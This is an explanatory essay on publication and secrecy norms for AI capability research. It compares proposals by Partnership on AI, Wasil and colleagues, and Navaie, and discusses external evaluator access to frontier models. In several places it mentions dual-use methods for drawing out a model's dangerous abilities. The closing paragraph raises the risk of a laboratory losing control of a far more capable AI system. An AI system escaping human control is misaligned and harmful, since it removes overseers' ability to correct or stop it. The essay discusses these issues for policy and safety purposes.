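Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get criticism from other scientists. He also expected people outside MIRI who worked on the same problems to lose a source of ideas. He still thought the research would go faster overall.

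In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated this verdict in its 2024 strategy update. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had turned to warning governments and the public. It believed that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

The research was speculative and might have failed in public too, so its failure is not evidence that secrecy was a mistake. But if MIRI had published it, outside critics might have found the problems sooner, and other researchers could have learned from what went wrong. It is also hard to credit the policy with preventing harm. MIRI was looking for an alternative to the deep learning that other laboratories were using, and Soares had acknowledged in 2018 that MIRI's ideas would probably matter less to AI capabilities if deep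 learning was already close to human-level AI. The companies that later built the most capable models used deep learning, so MIRI's secrecy probably did little to slow them.

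## Arguments over applying these norms to AI capability research

Academic AI researchers still publish most of their methods, while the companies with the best models increasingly keep theirs private. Critics of both practices have borrowed arguments from older fields, especially computer security, that do not always fit research that makes AI systems more capable.

### Whether openness helps defenders

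Supporters of openness say that publishing a method warns defenders and gives them something to study. This often works in computer security, where vendors can issue patches. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which are far harder to change. In one case they cite, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack relied on people recognising each other by voice, which they can hardly stop doing. Publicly warning people to distrust voices or news articles would also make them distrust genuine ones.

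Software that recognises AI-generated speech or text is only a partial remedy. To catch a caller imitating an executive with AI-generated speech, a company might have to monitor its employees' calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people. An attacker who has the detector can also discard any output it flags. In tests by its developers, articles from the fake-news model Grover were harder to detect after this kind of filtering, unless the detector had trained on many of the filtered articles.

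Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, points out that coordinated disclosure requires somebody to notify. A method for making realistic fake video exploits human eyesight, so there is no vendor to notify. Researchers could tell people who work on detection, but they would first have to check who was genuine, and asking around would reveal that the method existed.

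In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They were writing mainly about fake voices and text. Their argument is weaker for models that find software flaws, because vendors can patch the flaws, as Mozilla did with those Mythos Preview found. Capability research fits neither example well. Publishing a cheaper training method gives defenders no particular warning, because the method is not itself an attack. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which could probably discover such a method themselves.

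### Whether someone else would publish it anyway

Two students replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and a French researcher matched Google's secret quantum circuits in about two months. If a result will soon appear anyway, a researcher who withholds it seems to give up the credit and delay the benefits for little gain.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is persuasive when laboratories can agree on a rule and keep to it, but less helpful to a laboratory whose rivals have agreed to nothing. Partnership on AI describes an organisation that delays a system while it works on safeguards, and a competitor that uses the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards.

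A rule that leaves the decision to each laboratory can also fail through honest mistakes. Suppose ten laboratories discover the same dangerous method, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, applies a similar argument to the development of advanced AI. Even if 90% of the groups are cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and release powerful models, and open publication helps them. This is a good reason for a shared rule, but it also suggests that voluntary restraint by most of the field will achieve little.

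Secrets can also leak from laboratories. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. The chance of a leak is 92% if 500 of them know it and 39% if 100 do. (Wasil and colleagues give 60% for the second case, which is the chance that nobody leaks it.) A company therefore has a reason to tell as few staff as possible, which may exclude people who would have noticed a danger.

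### Checking claims of danger and safety

Outsiders need details to check a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to release, or safe enough to sell. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little access to be confident in their results. Many can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators in this position can miss a dangerous ability, or overestimate one because they have no time to repeat a test.

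Evaluators can have these details without the public having them. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the first, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the second, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the third, they can examine the whole model and retrain it. The first level might be enough for a minor update, and the third might suit a model with a sudden jump in ability.

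Deeper access has its own risks. The probabilities can reveal the size of a secret model, and an evaluator who works for several companies could carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that let evaluators use the model without receiving a copy of it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares AI research with medicine. Drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to make the drug. An AI company could likewise publish its safety tests and results while keeping its training methods secret. This answers much of the objection to secrecy, but to check a claim that a new training method halves costs, somebody outside the company still has to see the method, or at least a convincing proof of it.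 The company also usually chooses who gets access and what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it removed much of METR's evidence about AI research inside the company.

Publication does not guarantee that anyone will check a result, either. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and only one person assessed the papers, but the results suggest that the field would have to pay people to check its claims as well as publish the material they need.

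### Secrecy and concentrated power

If companies stop publishing their methods, a few may have knowledge that nobody else has. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the companies are working on and hold them to account. Partnership on AI warns that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property.

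Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term and might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But sharing code and scientific results could make the race between developers closer around the time that advanced AI arrives. A developer might then lose the race if it took any precaution that slowed its work or reduced its system's performance. Bostrom was more confident that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals would be valuable.

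Suppose a leading company has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 50. The leader discovers a method that doubles what each unit can do. If it keeps the method secret, it has the equivalent of 200 units against 50, a lead of four to one. If it publishes, the rival has the equivalent of 100, and the lead stays at two to one. Secrecy gives the leader more time to test its system before the rival catches up, but also more power over everyone else.

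Which effect matters more depends on what the leader does with its advantage. Wasil and colleagues favour restriction partly because they expect a race among 20 closely matched laboratories to be more reckless than a race among a few. They concede that restriction works only if the leading companies are fairly responsible. Outsiders cannot judge whether they are without information about their safety work and plans, so a company that wants to keep its methods secret should have to disclose more about both. Bostrom similarly favoured partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's goals.

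### Whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous result

The risks of AI capability research may be harder to judge than those of virus research. Members of the American biosecurity board disagreed even about papers on a single virus, while a reviewer of AI capability research may have to assess a faster way to do arithmetic, which could be used in almost any later system. Partnership on AI also points out that AI researchers rarely have training in risk assessment or the social sciences.

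Even a fairly specific forecast can soon prove wrong. In 2019, some critics of OpenAI's caution said that GPT-2 would be of little use for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. Later that year, Grover and a model from Salesforce began to overcome that limitation. A reviewer who followed Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole family of methods would have caught this problem. But the family of a general training method may include most of modern AI, so the advice does little to help a reviewer distinguish one capability paper from another.

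Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers ask themselves whether their work would have changed their thinking, or made it easier for them to build advanced AI, if another group had released it first. Researchers can answer this from their own expertise, without predicting any particular attack.

The drawback is that the answer would usually be "yes" for the best capability papers. A field that withheld all of them would publish mainly its less useful results. The same method might also let a university study large models it could not previously afford to train. The question is therefore useful for finding papers that need a careful decision, but a "yes" is a poor basis for withholding them automatically.

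Wasil and colleagues expected a laboratory's review board to examine only three to ten major decisions in full, since OpenAI had listed 18 publications in 2022. A conference would have far more to consider, as the ICLR workshop on self-improving AI alone accepted 110 papers.

### Four proposals

Partnership on AI published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Wasil and colleagues later proposed a plan for AI companies, and Navaie proposed a code for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) identifies one kind of knowledge that might be too sensitive to share but does not propose a procedure.

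| | Who decides | What stays private | Who may see it | Adoption | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Authors, research leaders and conferences | Nothing by default | Everyone | NeurIPS already had similar practices | Peer review, if a conference takes part |
| Wasil and colleagues | Company leaders, advised by an internal board | Findings that could speed up a race or spread dangerous abilities | Selected staff, until release | DeepMind already had a similar committee | The company itself |
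| Navaie | A committee that normally includes outsiders | Items the committee lists, with reasons | Vetted checkers, or nobody until a later date | Still a proposal | Suggested conditions set by conferences, funders and regulators |
| Tegmark and colleagues | Not specified | Possibly methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities | Not specified | Over 100 people took part, but it binds nobody | None |

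Partnership on AI asks researchers to report more about their work and to normalize discussion of its consequences. It asks research leaders to consider those consequences earlier and to praise staff who identify possible harms. It recommends that conferences consider the consequences as part of ordinary peer review and set up a separate process for judging risk. NeurIPS had announced both its impact statement and its checklist before these recommendations came out, so such measures are not evidence that the recommendations were influential. Describing possible harms could give attackers ideas, and Partnership on AI has suggested that authors might discuss them privately with reviewers.

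Wasil and colleagues propose a review board with at least one member from each of a company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about dangers, effects on competitors and alternatives to full publication. Each company would decide whether the board's advice was binding. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members, who would still be employees, might fear retaliation for opposing a paper their bosses wanted to publish.

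One proposal for findings that a company withholds is "responsive release". The researchers write a paper, record the date and store it in an encrypted archive with a short explanation of why they are withholding it. If another team publishes much the same finding, the first team releases its paper and can show that it made the finding first. Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century. Responsive release would reduce the pressure to publish for credit, although the two teams would probably have to share the attention. But if every laboratory adopted the policy, each could be waiting for another to publish first. The papers would then stay secret unless the researchers chose to release them after a time limit.

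Navaie's code applies to research that claims to make AI safer, not to capability research in general, but it has the most detailed procedure for withholding information. At the lowest of four disclosure levels, researchers publish everything the law allows. At the second, they remove sensitive details. At the third, they share those details only with vetted people. At the highest, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen.

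To restrict anything, a committee must explain who could misuse it and in what way, how much harm is likely, and whether a milder restriction would work. It must also choose a disclosure level and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members sign a public record of the decision. Anyone can challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of that committee's members must be new to the case.

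This would make it harder for a company to call something too dangerous without giving a reason. However, rivals would also learn from the public record that there is a secret worth looking for, which was Gidney's main objection to Google's announcement. Responsive release avoids that problem, but outsiders cannot challenge a decision they do not know about.

Navaie recognises that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. Conferences could therefore make parts of it a condition of acceptance, and funders could spend 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important claims. So far, Navaie has tested only whether people can score papers against the code consistently, not whether the disclosure procedure would prevent harm. Two assessors agreed on 83% of 24 scores.

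Tegmark and colleagues identified a narrower category of sensitive knowledge. They wrote that companies and countries, even competing ones, often have a common interest in warning each other about a dangerous system, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, as distinct from just testing it, "could be sensitive to share". Evaluators need these methods to find out the worst a model can do, but an attacker with access to the same model could use them to cause harm.

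*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) omits that caution from the corresponding passage and describes better tests for dangerous abilities as a shared global interest. It also states that it is not a policy. Scientists from many countries have therefore agreed that these methods are important, but they have not agreed on who should have them.

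### A cheaper way to train a model

Suppose a company discovers a method that cuts the cost of training a capable model from $100 million to $50 million. Its researchers write a paper that contains nothing about weapons or hacking.

Under Partnership on AI's recommendations, the company's research leaders would ideally have discussed the consequences before the work was finished. The authors would explain how large an advance the method was, what it was for and how much computing power they had used. They would also discuss how more groups, including careless ones, could now afford to train such a model. Conference reviewers would consider this discussion along with the science. Partnership on AI accepts that some work needs a delayed or partial release, but thinks publishing as openly as possible is probably right in most cases. A method with so many ordinary uses would probably be published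 in full.

Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, the paper on the new method would probably stay in the company's archive. They give the Chinchilla scaling laws as an example of what to hold back. These came from a 2022 DeepMind paper on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between making a model larger and training it on more data. The new method would help competitors in much the same way. The researchers would have to admit in the questionnaire that the same paper from a rival would have helped them. The board might have two weeks to advise the company's leaders, who would make the final decision.

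The two proposals differ most clearly over whether to disclose the amount of computing used. Partnership on AI wants authors to report it, but this paper's main result is that half the computing is enough. A rival who learned this would know that a better method existed, even if the company withheld every detail. Wasil and colleagues would therefore withhold that kind of general knowledge about progress too.

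Conference review and review by a company's board also give the judgement to different people. Conference reviewers have less reason to protect the company's profits, but they might not see the paper until it was already online. The board could step in earlier, but its members would work for a business that gained from secrecy.

A leading company would probably keep such a valuable method secret with or without a review board, so the board might change little except the company's stated reason for secrecy. A review might make more difference at a university, where researchers have stronger career reasons to publish. But a university team would have no safety, governance and security teams to form a board from. Navaie's committee would be easier to copy, since it needs only the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert.

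### Strengthening society's defences instead

If useful knowledge will spread anyway, governments and companies could do more to make its misuse less harmful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. On that view, society may have time to prepare for abilities that already exist in a laboratory.

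Casper and Mindermann made resilience a separate research area in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They estimated that open-weight models were three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Their priorities include faster patching of important software, wider screening of DNA orders and shared reports of serious incidents. These measures can help whether an attacker learned a method from a paper, rediscovered it or downloaded a model that could provide it. They also do not require reviewers to predict which capability papers will be dangerous.

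Resilience can take too long to build, because defenders are often large organisations that change slowly, while a criminal with a capable AI agent may need nobody else's cooperation. Verizon found that many organisations took weeks to fix flaws that attackers were already using. A few months of secrecy could help if defenders used the time well, so resilience works better alongside restriction than in place of it. Casper and Mindermann likewise describe resilience as a complement to prevention.

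Outside defenders can also do less about some dangers. A hospital can keep backups in case ransomware locks its files, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order. Nobody has an equally tested defence against a laboratory losing control of an AI system far more capable than people. When research might lead to that loss of control, safety depends much more on how the laboratory works and on whether anyone outside can stop it.
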